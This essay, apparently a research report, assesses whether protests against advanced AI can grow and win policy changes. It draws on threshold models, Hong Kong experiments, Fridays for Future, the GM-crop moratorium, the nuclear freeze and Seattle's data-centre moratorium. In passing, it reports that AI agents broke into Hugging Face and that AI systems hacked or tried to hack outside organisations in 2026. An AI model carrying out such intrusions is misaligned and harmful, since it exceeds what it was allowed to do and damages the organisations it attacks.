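4. The chain continues until all 100 people are protesting.

If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the instigator still starts, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people, so nobody joins. Turnout falls from 100 to 1, although the average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, a difference too small for any opinion poll to detect. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

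In general, let *F*(*x*) be the percentage of people whose threshold is *x* percent or lower. If *x* percent have already joined, *F*(*x*) percent are willing to, so the crowd keeps growing until *F*(*x*) = *x*. Granovetter also applied this to thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25 percent. If their standard deviation (a measure of how spread out they are) is 12 points, the protest stalls at about 4 percent of the group, but if it is 13 points, nearly everyone joins.

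Two cities with almost identical opinions about AI could therefore have marches of very different sizes. This makes turnout a less reliable signal for politicians, since a crowd may be small only because too few people joined early on to draw in the rest. The most devoted activists also have a role here that they lack in Lohmann's model, because without them nobody else would have a protest to join.

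The hunger strikes of September 2025 look like a very short chain, which Reichstadter started and Trazzi and Sheremet followed. Few other people can have been willing to join a hunger strike once three people were on it.

The model is better at explaining turnout afterwards than at predicting it, because nobody can observe thresholds in advance. It also assumes that people become keener to join as a crowd grows, which is not always true. For *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Cantoni, Yang and colleagues asked university students in Hong Kong whether they planned to attend the annual pro-democracy march of 1 July 2016, and how many others they thought would go. The day before the march, they told some of the students how many of their fellow students planned to attend. These students became less likely to go if the number was higher than they had thought, and more likely if it was lower.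 They seem to have felt less need to march when they expected others to do so.

That march was a large annual event, so one more person hardly mattered. At a protest of ten people, a newcomer matters much more but also feels more exposed, and it is hard to say which would have more influence on the decision to join.

### What taking part does to people

A protest can also grow from one year to the next if the people who attend come back. Comparing people who have protested with people who have not is a poor way to test whether attending one protest makes people more likely to attend another, since keen people are more likely to attend both.

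Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021) avoided the problem in *Persistent Political Engagement*, another experiment with students in Hong Kong. They offered randomly chosen students money to help estimate the size of the crowd at the march of 1 July 2017, which required attending. They also varied the share of students in each subject and year who received the offer. A year later, they asked who had attended the 2018 march, for which they had offered no money.

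The offer in 2017 raised attendance in 2018, but only among students who had enough classmates with the same offer. Going to a march without friends seems to have had no lasting effect. A natural explanation is that people who marched together remind and encourage each other the next time.

The Tea Party's larger second-year rallies in the counties that had stayed dry also suggest that one protest can build the next.

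This suggests that a group such as PauseAI gains more from five friends who come together than from five strangers who each saw a post online. Regulars give newcomers someone to meet, but a core of people who already know each other has fewer friends left to bring. However, the Hong Kong students were marching in a movement that already drew tens of thousands of people, and no comparable experiment has tested whether attending a first AI protest leads people to attend a second.

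### From one pupil to a million

Fridays for Future, the school strike movement for the climate, is the most famous example of a protest that grew from almost nothing. On 20 August 2018, Greta Thunberg, then 15, sat down outside the Swedish parliament instead of going to school. She had asked other young people to join her, but none wanted to. Others joined her on the second day. After Sweden's general election that September, she continued every Friday.

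On 15 March 2019, less than seven months after Greta Thunberg began her school strike, more than a million people in over 100 countries took part in a global strike, according to the organisers. Growing from one person to a million in that time is equivalent to doubling about every ten days.

In Granovetter's terms, Thunberg was the instigator, and the person who joined her on the second day had a threshold of 1. Conditions were also unusually favorable. Most people had known about climate change for years, Sweden had just had a summer of heat and forest fires, and environmental groups could help with publicity. Schools also bring close groups of friends together in one place, which is close to the condition under which the students in Hong Kong came back. Any pupil could copy the protest without money or permission from a central organization.

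In *The Power of Youth*, Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues (2022) collected information on nearly 4,000 climate protests in Germany and used mobile phone data to estimate how many people from each area had attended. Where the movement was stronger, the Green Party gained more votes in state and national elections in 2019 and afterwards. The researchers used several methods to separate the effect of the protests from any existing trend towards the Greens.

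Most of the strikers were too young to vote. The study found evidence that they influenced their parents, that Green politicians posted more about the climate, and that local newspapers covered the environment more. German voters also had an established party to turn to, as Tea Party supporters did.

The movement's influence on policy is harder to establish. On 20 September 2019, while huge crowds were striking across Germany, the government agreed on a package of climate measures, which the strikers rejected as far too weak. Ministers had been working on the package since the spring, so that day's strikes did not cause it, but months of protest may well have made it more ambitious.

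This evidence does not show how likely the next lone protester is to attract others. Thunberg is famous because her strike grew, and nobody keeps a list of the teenagers who protested outside a parliament for three weeks and then stopped.

### The 3.5 percent figure

Activists, including Extinction Rebellion in Britain, often aim to get 3.5 percent of the population to take part. The figure comes from Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which Chenoweth wrote with Maria Stephan, compared 323 violent and non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5 percent of the population actively took part at its peak.

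In Britain, 3.5 percent of the population would be about 2.4 million people. The London march of 21 November 2026 had about 1,000, by the highest count.

The figure is a poor target for a movement that wants a law, because all of the campaigns were trying to overthrow a government, expel an occupying power or win independence. To stay in office, a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to obey orders. When millions protest, many soldiers have relatives in the crowd, and some refuse to shoot. An elected government that declines to pause AI development does not face that danger, so it can let the protesters go home and wait for the next election.

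Even for revolutions, 3.5 percent is a pattern in past cases, not a law. Chenoweth pointed out in 2020 that the Bahraini uprising that began in 2011 had failed with a larger share of the population taking part, and that most successful non-violent campaigns had won with less than 3.5 percent. Very few campaigns reach that threshold, and those that do probably have the sympathy of a much larger share of the public, so the turnout may be as much a sign that a government is about to fall as a cause of its fall.

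The number of people needed to win a policy demand varies too much for any single threshold to apply. A town council might refuse a building permit because 50 residents turned up, while a government could ignore a million people who wanted it to break with an ally.

### The dispute over starting small

People who worry about AI disagree about whether it was worth protesting before many others were ready to join. *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong about how to warn the public of existential risk, led to an unusually direct argument about this question.

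An organiser of PauseAI's protests argued that "small protests are the only way to get to big protests". Movements very rarely begin with a huge crowd, and those that seem to appear suddenly usually follow years of groundwork.

A sceptic replied that he had been involved in the protests against SOPA, an American bill on online piracy, and Stuttgart 21, a railway station project in Germany. As he remembered it, both had started fairly big, without months of small protests first. His best guess was that a movement that does not grow substantially for many months is unlikely to start growing, so beginning early has little value. He also thought early protests might have "a bit of an inoculation effect", so that people who had seen a small, odd-looking group would take less notice of a larger one later, though he did not think this effect was very big.

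Another participant pointed out that southern Germany had a long history of environmental protest before Stuttgart 21. The sceptic accepted that such preconditions mattered, but said they mostly did not take the form of years of small protests on the same issue. Both sides therefore agree that large protests need preparation, but disagree about whether a small AI protest group is the right kind.

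The more persuasive case for starting early relies on a focusing event, a sudden, visible incident that puts an issue on the public agenda. On this view, a small group need not grow steadily, as long as it has a name, a mailing list and people who know how to run a march when many others suddenly want to act. One participant said that the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 led to mass protests in Germany, where the anti-nuclear movement was strong, and to almost nothing in other countries. That exaggerates the contrast, since Japan also had large protests. But the general idea has support from the political scientist Thomas Birkland, who found that disasters do more to change the political agenda when organised groups are ready to use them, as environmental groups were after oil spills.

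The post's author had a different objection. Small protests can bring together people who are already worried, but only once enough people are worried, and a stranger's first impression of the issue might be of "crazy fringe protestors". The author therefore thought that informing the public should come first. *One year of PauseAI UK* partly accepts this division of labour. The group does not think that persuading the public is what it does best, and expects other organisations and the progress of AI itself to do most of that. It sees its own job as turning existing worry into action.

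There is little direct evidence of inoculation. ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024) quotes a post by Garrison Lovely, who watched PauseAI's protest in New York in May 2024. He wrote that most passers-by ignored it and that all the reactions he saw were supportive. People who walk past without noticing are unlikely to be put off a march two years later. It is more plausible that journalists lose interest in a protest they have seen before.

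### London and San Francisco as tests

PauseAI UK reports that its protests have roughly doubled in size every seven months. About 20 people attended its London protest in May 2024, according to ReadWrite, and about 300 marched in February 2026, which works out at a doubling every five and a half months.

A commenter on the group's review objected that half of the February crowd belonged to Pull the Plug, which co-organised the march. Counting only 150 people makes the estimate about seven and a half months. Miller thought 150 was a little low, since many people had come for both groups, but agreed that nobody should treat seven months as an exact figure. He also said that a protest in February 2025 had been smaller because he had been too busy to put much work into it. In his experience, attendance always depends strongly on how much work goes into organising.

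The trend has roughly continued. If crowds doubled every seven months, a crowd of 300 would have grown to about 720 by the November march, and a crowd of 150 to about 360. Estimates of the actual crowd range from "hundreds" to 1,000. London's protests stayed at a few dozen people for two years and then grew, which makes them a counterexample to the sceptic's rule of thumb.

PauseAI's organiser admitted during the LessWrong argument that attendance in San Francisco had been "about constant (25-40)", a pattern the sceptic considered a bad sign. Marches there in March and July 2026 drew crowds of around 200 or more, but a different group, Stop the AI Race, organised them. The earlier protests may have helped the city's activists, or Trazzi may simply have been better at drawing a crowd after his hunger strike.

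The newest groups offer some support to the sceptic, because they had not spent years protesting about AI. Pull the Plug launched in January 2026 and co-led the London march the following month, and Irreplaceable held its walkout about two months after launching. But both drew on older movements. A co-founder of Extinction Rebellion helped to set up Pull the Plug, and Irreplaceable's founders were also experienced campaigners. Long preparation seems to have helped, even when it was for another cause.

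### The surge in sign-ups

In the summer of 2026, PauseAI got the kind of event it had been waiting for. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled from about 50 to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face incident and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, according to an October 2026 Guardian report republished by Formosa Deportiva. The group also organised protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, which it could hardly have done without existing chapters. Miller said that handing out leaflets outside Brixton station in London had never been so easy.

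The same report describes Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who joined Pull the Plug after a summer of growing alarm about the hack and Coxon's resignation. By October she was filming as fellow activists disrupted a dinner in London where an Nvidia executive was speaking. She had never taken direct action before, but she had planned the disruption with a former climate protester and a campaigner with anti-nuclear experience. This fits the argument for readiness, since the news brought in a beginner and the group supplied people who knew what to do.

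Signing up is much easier than protesting, though. Two dozen people came to OpenAI's office on 20 October, after all of this news, and about as many had marched in September. Other groups organised both events, and held them on weekdays, so turnout is an imperfect measure of PauseAI's recruitment. But anyone in San Francisco newly alarmed about AI could have gone, and very few people did.

A surge in sign-ups may be barely noticeable at protests. PauseAI has groups in 17 countries, so 681 sign-ups is an average of 40 per country. If one in five attends a protest, each country gains about eight marchers. Passers-by would not see the difference unless the surge lasted for months or the newcomers brought friends.

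The November march in London suggests the same. It followed the most alarming few months of AI news so far. If 1,000 people came, attendance was about 40 percent above the existing trend, assuming the trend starts from 300 people. If only 500 came, attendance was below that trend. The comparison looks better for PauseAI if the trend starts from 150.

PauseAI UK hopes for much larger protests. In one of the two scenarios in *One year of PauseAI UK*, a serious but survivable AI catastrophe frightens millions of people, the group announces a protest, a million people come to Westminster, and the prime minister commits to negotiating a global pause. The commenter calculated that steady doubling would produce only about 10,000 marchers by early 2029, so the catastrophe would have to multiply the crowd by 100. He put the chance of the whole scenario at about 0.5 percent by multiplying three estimates: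 a 50 percent chance that protests keep doubling, a 10 percent chance of such a catastrophe, and a 10 percent chance that the government responds.

Miller objected that the last two are not independent, because a government is much more likely to act after a catastrophe. He also put the chance of a warning at 30 percent. If the government then had a 50 percent chance of responding, the result would be 7.5 percent, 15 times the commenter's figure. Neither calculation is based on much data, and a frightened public might protest in Westminster in large numbers even if PauseAI UK did not exist.

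PauseAI UK also models the public as a bell curve, but its curve shows how much evidence about AI each person needs before becoming concerned. In that model, people respond to AI and not to each other, so concern should rise fairly smoothly as the technology improves. Turnout may not rise as smoothly if people also wait to see who else is marching, as Granovetter assumed. A city's residents could grow steadily more worried for years while its protests stayed at two dozen people, and then an unexpectedly large crowd could turn out.

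### Who will be there to organise it

Staying ready to grow costs money every month, including the many months in which nothing happens. PauseAI UK spends about £100,000 a year. PauseAI's global organisation had covered all of it but could do so only until mid-2026, and the British group had secured no money beyond then. The global organisation had spent less than $600,000 in three years and had enough left to last until October, so the money was due to run out just as the sign-ups arrived.

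Both organisations seem to have survived, since PauseAI UK held its march in November. But they had few people to receive the newcomers. Before the summer, Miller counted about 20 British volunteers who worked behind the scenes for more than three hours a month, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably turn up when asked. If one in ten of the 681 sign-ups came from Britain, those 20 volunteers had to find something for about 68 newcomers to do in a single week.

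PauseAI UK has built an online platform, Catalyse, that gives new volunteers a list of tasks and a route to larger projects. Miller's target is 10,000 dedicated volunteers, and he redefined "dedicated" as giving five hours a month, including time at protests. He estimated that, with the funding and staff he had, the chance of reaching this target before AI transforms the world was 20 percent, rising to about 50 percent with ten staff.

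These are a fundraiser's estimates, but the Hong Kong experiment gives some reason to think staff would help. Newcomers who sign up alone after a frightening headline resemble the students who marched without their classmates and did not come back. Someone has to introduce these newcomers to each other while the story is still in the news.

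## Earlier campaigns to halt a technology

AI campaigners usually point to two earlier campaigns when they hear that nobody can stop a profitable technology. One opposed genetically modified crops in Europe in the late 1990s, and European governments stopped approving them for more than five years. The other called for a freeze on nuclear weapons in the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to one, but they later signed treaties that cut their arsenals.

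### How Europe stopped approving GM crops

In early 1996 Europe looked likely to accept genetically modified (GM) crops, which carry genes that scientists have inserted, for instance to help the plant survive a weedkiller. Environmental groups had questioned their safety since the 1980s, but few people took notice. Two British supermarket chains were selling a purée clearly labelled as made from GM tomatoes, and it sold well because it was cheap.

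Within about three years the position had reversed:

1. March 1996: the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". BSE had nothing to do with GM crops, but ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe.
2. Late 1996: GM soya arrived from the United States already mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not easily avoid it. Activists blocked ships, and a few undressed in protest at the World Food Summit in Rome.
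3. 1997: Austria and Luxembourg banned a GM maize that the EU had just approved, and other countries later introduced bans of their own.
4. March 1998: the British supermarket chain Iceland gave up GM ingredients. Other large European chains and food manufacturers followed by the spring of 1999.
5. June 1999: France, Italy, Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules.

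The five governments held 30 of the 87 votes in the EU's Council of Ministers, and 26 were enough to deny a crop the qualified majority it needed. The European Commission could legally have approved crops anyway, as it had with the maize in 1997, but it stopped trying. The EU approved no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004. People call this moratorium "de facto" because no law created it.

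### How much the protests had to do with it

Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, estimated that protests raised the chance of the GM moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points, for example from 30 to 70 percent. Harrison, who has taken part in several AI protests, also wrote a longer study of the GM campaign, based on 70 to 80 hours of research and a survey of six historians.

The longer study concludes that small protests can work. Activists dressed as superheroes got a lot of press by occupying Monsanto's offices, and the study found no demonstration against GM crops in those years that drew tens of thousands of people. It reports only 50 to 60 percent confidence that the GM campaign is a useful analogy for AI, and more confidence in its history than in its lessons for AI.

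The demonstrations were small, but they had a large movement behind them. In April 1997 more than 1.2 million Austrians, about a fifth of the electorate, signed an official petition against genetic engineering. Green parties were in government in France, Germany and Italy by the time of the 1999 declaration. A few people in costume could therefore draw attention to an issue on which large organisations and some ministers already agreed with them.

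The sociologist Rachel Schurman attributes much of the European campaign's success to the structure of the food industry. Supermarkets competed fiercely for shoppers and sold many products under their own names, so they had a lot to lose from a food scare. They could also switch to ordinary soya and maize fairly cheaply. Campaigners didn't need to persuade Monsanto once supermarkets had stopped buying genetically modified ingredients.

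Activists also pulled up trial crops, sometimes in secret, to make research more expensive rather than to get publicity. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, though they would probably have fallen anyway, since companies have little reason to test crops they cannot sell. The movement does not seem to have lost much support over the destruction, and in 2000 an English jury acquitted 28 Greenpeace activists of criminal damage to a field of GM maize.

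The effect of BSE is the hardest to separate from that of the protests. BSE made people distrust official assurances about food just as GM soya arrived, so opposition might have risen without any campaign. Opposition rose between 1996 and 1999 from 33 to 51 percent in Britain and from 46 to 65 percent in France. But it was campaigners, with the help of newspapers, who connected BSE to soya.

A similar campaign in the United States failed, so protest alone was clearly not enough. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth opposed GM crops in both places, but by 2018 American farmers were growing more than 70 million hectares of them, compared with roughly 0.1 million in the EU. Americans had not been through the BSE crisis, their Green Party had no ministers, and no state could hold up federal approvals the way five governments held up the EU's. Biotechnology companies also spent over $140 million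 on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003. Two cases are too few to establish which difference mattered most.

Even in Europe the victory was limited. Farmers there still feed their animals large amounts of imported GM soya, and companies kept developing new GM crops for other markets.

### From a four-page proposal to a million marchers

In April 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher and doctoral student, published a "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" with three peace organisations. It proposed that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner explains in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that peace groups had until then been asking the United States to stop alone. Forsberg told them that most Americans would support a halt if the Soviet Union had to stop as well.

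Local activists put the freeze on the ballot in three state Senate districts in western Massachusetts that November, against the wishes of the movement's leaders, who thought it was too early. According to Wittner, it won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) reports that it received 59 percent of the vote and that Ronald Reagan carried the same districts.

Politics Outdoors (2026) points out that small groups had been protesting against nuclear weapons since the weapons were first thought of. Their concerns reached a wider public in 1982, partly because of Reagan's huge military build-up. That March, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed a nuclear freeze. On 12 June, nearly a million people rallied in New York, then the largest political rally in American history. That autumn, voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it.

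The largest demonstration therefore came more than two years into the campaign. Until then the movement had grown mainly through petitions, council resolutions and local votes, which gave politicians much better evidence of public support than a small march could.

The freeze campaign had less success in Congress. In August 1982, two months after the New York rally, the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202. The House passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983, but the Republican-controlled Senate rejected a similar measure by 58 to 40 that October.

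The freeze movement may have had more influence on a related vote in December 1982, when Congress withheld money for immediate production of the MX, a new long-range missile. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited the movement and wrote that no modern president had previously lost a vote on an important weapons programme. But the House released some of the money within weeks of passing the freeze resolution, and the United States eventually deployed 50 of the missiles.

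### Did the movement change Reagan's policy?

Wittner argues that the nuclear freeze campaign influenced Reagan. Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms control agreement that earlier presidents had negotiated, and members of his administration had talked of fighting and winning a nuclear war. In April 1982, shortly after senators introduced a freeze resolution, he began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". He told people who protested against nuclear war, "I'm with you."

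The White House took the movement seriously. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, chaired a group from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies that sent officials around the country to argue against a freeze. He recalled fearing that the movement could affect the 1984 election. In autumn 1983, Reagan told his secretary of state that if things got "hotter and hotter" and arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons.

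The Western peace movement also influenced policy through the Soviet government. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, met its leaders and said that his "new thinking" had absorbed demands from antiwar organisations. In 1987 he and Reagan agreed to eliminate their countries' intermediate-range land-based missiles.

One argument against crediting the protests is that Reagan had proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles in November 1981, seven months before the New York rally, and the 1987 treaty was close to what he had proposed. His administration never accepted a freeze, and from late 1983 it stationed hundreds of new missiles in Western Europe despite enormous protests there. Reagan's admirers argue that the new missiles gave the Soviet Union a reason to negotiate, and that a freeze would have left the existing Soviet missiles in place and prevented the treaty.

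Reagan also suffered no obvious harm at the polls. He won 49 states in 1984 against a Democrat who supported a freeze. Press coverage of the movement fell rapidly after 1983, so the movement was no longer much of a threat to him by the time he signed the treaty.

Reagan made his 1981 proposal a month after about a quarter of a million people had marched in Bonn, so European protests may have influenced it even though the American movement was still small. His change of tone was less complete than Harrison's account suggests. According to Wittner, Reagan said "I'm with you" in April 1982, but claimed that November that "foreign agents" had helped to start the campaign. Harrison describes the opposite order, with Reagan first accusing the protesters of being Soviet dupes and later saying "I'm with you".

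The historian Henry Maar concludes in his dissertation, *The Challenge of Peace*, that the campaign failed in its main aims but forced the administration to soften its language and make serious arms control proposals. The evidence is strongest for protest's effect on the administration's language, because the change came quickly and officials admitted their alarm. It is weakest for the treaties, because so much else happened before 1987, above all Gorbachev's rise to power. Harrison similarly estimates that protest made Reagan's shift 20 to 40 percentage points more likely, but the later treaties only 5 to 15 points more likely.

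The gains did not last, whatever caused them. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Other long-standing treaties had already broken down, according to *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't* (Albertson, 2026).

### The freeze as a model for AI

In September 2026 Lovely recommended the nuclear freeze as a model for people who want to stop companies replacing humans with machines. He thinks Forsberg's idea spread because it was simple and ambitious, and because it applied to both sides. Earlier campaigns against single weapons had relied on technical arguments that most people avoided. The freeze attracted radical pacifists, retired admirals, labour unions and advocates of a balanced budget. Its strongest backers were religious groups.

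Less than a month later, Irreplaceable held its October walkout under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". By December, the comparison with the nuclear freeze movement had become common enough for a conservative critic to attack it. *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (Rothman, 2026) repeated the columnist Charles Krauthammer's earlier verdict that the freeze was "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

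Lovely's account of how the movement grew is convincing, and AI groups could copy much of it. Town meetings and local ballots cost little, and they let people who don't want to march take part. But the campaign never won a freeze, which is discouraging for anyone who thinks growth is the main problem. It had a million marchers, a majority in the House and a place in the Democratic Party's presidential platform, and an average of 72 percent of Americans supported it in five polls in 1983.

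### A sample with failures in it

Temper, Avila and colleagues (2020), in *Movements Shaping Climate Futures*, studied 649 local movements against energy projects around the world, of which 371 opposed fossil fuels and the rest opposed low-carbon projects such as dams. This is a better guide to the odds than two famous campaigns. Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* summarises the results for fossil fuels:

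| Type of project | Cases | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal mines and power stations | 138 | Cancelled or delayed | 28% |
| Oil and gas extraction and refining | 160 | Movement's demands met | 18% |
| Fracking | 35 | Cancelled | 26% |
| Pipelines and similar infrastructure | 38 | Stopped, suspended or lost key investors | 39% |

Across all the cases, about 25 percent won at least a delay or a similar result, though Climate Emergency Fund, which gives money to protest groups, calls these movements "highly effective". The categories also measure different things, since a pipeline that has lost an investor may still go ahead, while a cancelled fracking project usually will not.

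A quarter is still a high rate for local groups facing energy companies, but some of these projects would have failed even if nobody had opposed them. Developers sometimes abandon coal plants when they cannot finance them or when gas becomes cheaper. The sample has no similar, unopposed projects for comparison. It also comes from an atlas of environmental conflicts, which includes a dispute only if someone thought it worth recording. Opposition could also be dangerous, and in about 10 percent of all the cases an activist was murdered.

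Protests can delay a project without preventing it. In 2016 thousands of people camped near the Standing Rock reservation in North Dakota to stop the Dakota Access oil pipeline. That December the US Army refused permission for the pipeline to cross under a lake, but Donald Trump's administration granted it two months later, and oil was flowing by June 2017. A researcher who measured the outcome at the end of 2016 would have recorded a success.

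### Selection on success

Protest looks far more successful in the academic literature than in the energy sample. Climate Emergency Fund notes that 50 of the 54 movements in the review by Amenta and colleagues had some positive political outcome. The gap is partly due to counting any positive outcome, and probably also arises because scholars prefer to study the largest movements.

Suppose that 1,000 groups have campaigned against a technology, and that 20 of them saw it halted. A historian studies those 20, finds that 16 held demonstrations, and concludes that demonstrations work. Now add the 980 failures:

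| | Halted | Not halted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held demonstrations | 16 | 784 | 2% |
| Held none | 4 | 196 | 2% |

In this example demonstrations made no difference. Most successful groups held them because most groups did. If only 400 groups had demonstrated, the same 16 successes would give them a success rate of 4 percent, against 0.7 percent for the other 600, and demonstrations would look very useful. A historian who studies only the 20 successes cannot tell these two cases apart.

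Harrison looked for technologies that protest "might have been influential" in restraining, and found seven, including nuclear power in Germany and the gases that damaged the ozone layer. This was a reasonable approach for his purpose, which was to show that restraint is possible. But he set aside technologies that governments gave up without much help from protesters. The US Senate, for example, stopped funding a supersonic airliner in 1971 after its costs rose and engineers ran into serious technical problems. Such cases are also needed, because they show that governments give up some technologies for other reasons.

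The estimates themselves are informed guesses, as Harrison makes clear. Most of them rest on two to four hours of reading per case.

### How frontier AI compares

Even a perfect sample of past campaigns would be a useful guide to the AI protests only if AI resembled the technologies those campaigns opposed. The table compares AI with those technologies on five points that seem to have affected the campaigns' outcomes.

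| | GM crops in Europe | Nuclear weapons in the 1980s | Fossil fuel projects | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Ordinary crops | Existing arsenals | Other sites or energy sources | Existing AI models |
| Producers | A few large companies | Mainly two governments | Usually one developer | A handful of companies, mostly American or Chinese |
| Military value | Almost none | Very high | Usually low | High |
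| Visible harm | None clearly shown, but BSE caused alarm | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Spills, pollution, lost land | Break-ins by AI systems |
| Who can say no | Supermarkets and national governments | The two governments | Permit offices, courts, lenders | The companies and their governments |

Harrison worried in 2023 that AI companies would resist restrictions harder than the makers of ozone-damaging gases had, because those makers had other chemicals to sell and nothing could replace frontier models. The lack of substitutes is less of a problem if only larger models are frozen, since customers could keep the ones they already use, much as Forsberg's proposal let both superpowers keep their existing weapons. The loss would fall mainly on the companies and their investors.

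Those investors now have a great deal at stake. Monsanto was worth about $25 billion in the late 1990s (roughly $47 billion in today's money). Anthropic was worth around $1.3 trillion at the end of November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The argument that GM campaigners had beaten a stronger lobby than AI campaigners faced was reasonable in 2023, when Anthropic was worth about $5 billion, but it no longer is.

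Campaigners can now point to more visible harm from AI than in 2023, when it had no equivalent of Hiroshima or even of BSE. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists six incidents between July and September 2026. In most of them, AI systems hacked or tried to hack outside organisations. These incidents are alarming, but the list includes no deaths, and a hacked company is harder to picture than a sick cow or a destroyed city.

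The biggest difference between AI and GM crops is that AI has military value. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and a Singapore-based military scholar called an AI deal between Washington and Beijing "next to impossible", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty*. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants such a treaty, cites the agreement between Reagan and Gorbachev, who also led hostile powers. That is a fair counterexample, although their agreement needed a Soviet leader who wanted disarmament.

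An AI treaty would also be harder to verify than a nuclear arms treaty. Inspectors can count missiles and track the material for warheads, but "AI has no plutonium," as a former nuclear war planner wrote in Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), and anyone can copy a finished model. He opposes a freeze that binds only the United States, but thinks treaties could cover things outsiders can observe, such as large amounts of computing power. Training frontier models takes so much computing power that limiting it seems more practical than inspecting every program.

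The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* questions whether even nuclear treaties worked, because four more countries have acquired the bomb since the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But in 1963 John F. Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Limiting the spread to four more countries was a considerable success if the aim was to slow it rather than stop it completely. American military protection may deserve more of the credit than the treaty, as the article argues.

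The last difference, who has the power to refuse, may be the most important for small groups. GM campaigners who lost at the EU level could still win in Austria, and those who lost in parliament could still persuade a supermarket chain. Pipeline opponents can go to a permit office, a court or a bank. Each of these gave campaigners a separate chance, and some were small enough for a few dozen people to influence the decision.

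Frontier AI offers fewer chances of that kind. Towns and supermarkets cannot refuse a training run, though a town can sometimes refuse the data centre where a company wants to do it. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by six weeks for safety reasons. He could do that without anyone's permission, but in the same essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Sanders has introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause other advanced systems, and plans to reintroduce it in January, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). The bill would have to pass both houses of Congress.

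## Local protests against data centres

Companies need data centres to train larger AI models. These buildings full of computers can use as much electricity as a city, and in the United States they usually need permission from a town or county. Protests over that permission are often as small as the marches on AI companies' offices, but local officials can refuse permission, and in 2026 many did.

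### Rallies of a dozen to 150 people

Opponents of data centres held 142 protests in 42 states on 18 July 2026, according to Reuters' *Data center opponents stage 142 protests across 42 US states* (2026). A month earlier, Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026) reported 13 planned locations. The organiser was Humans First, a conservative group co-founded by Amy Kremer, an early Tea Party leader.

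The group had no national headcount. About a dozen people attended in each of Atlanta and Tyler, Texas, where the organiser was a first-time activist. Around 50 attended in Imperial County, California, in temperatures above 38°C. Some local organisers had hoped for more. At a guessed average of 30 people per protest, the total would be about 4,300. That is roughly 1 percent of the lowest estimate for the Tea Party rallies of April 2009, to which Kremer compared the movement.

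Washington state had 19 events on 4 October, all calling for a statewide moratorium. Common Dreams reports that 150 people marched in Spokane and about 60 in Walla Walla, while ten volunteers handed out flyers in Beacon Hill, Seattle. In Wenatchee, activists asked passers-by to initial a poster under "YES" or "NO" to a moratorium. They got 24 yeses and no noes, though this was not a representative poll. They planned to take the poster to a county commissioner that Wednesday, whereas few people who march against OpenAI can visit a decision-maker so soon afterwards.

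### Seattle from April to June

Seattle's emergency moratorium on data centres is unusually well documented. In April 2026, reports emerged that four companies had approached Seattle City Light, the city's electric utility, about building five large data centres. The centres could together draw 369 megawatts, enough for about 300,000 homes, according to Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework*. Mayor Katie Wilson suggested a moratorium that same month.

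Council members later said they had received more than 98,000 emails on the issue, GeekWire reports. Members of Amazon Employees for Climate Justice testified at two meetings in the week before the vote. On 9 June more than 50 people spoke to the council, none in favour of data centres. Many wanted a permanent ban. The council voted 9–0 for a one-year moratorium, which it can extend by six months.

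The council controls land use but not what AI companies develop, so its ordinance stops the city from accepting or approving applications for data centres above 20 megavolt-amperes, roughly the load of 16,000 homes. About 30 smaller centres can stay open, and each can expand by up to 20 megavolt-amperes. The council passed the ordinance as an emergency measure, which let it act before holding the required public hearing. GeekWire could not say whether the moratorium would stop the developer Digital Realty from building at one site, for which it had applied 11 days before the vote.

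It is also unclear what persuaded the council. In its press release, the council credited "immense public outcry", but politicians like to tell voters that they listened. The mayor had suggested a pause weeks before the June testimony, and the five centres would have needed about a third as much power as the whole city uses on an average day. That demand alone might have worried a council that oversees the utility. Refusing was also fairly easy, since neither Amazon nor Microsoft runs data centres inside the city. The Seattle Times opinion article *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026) called the decision symbolic politics with real costs.

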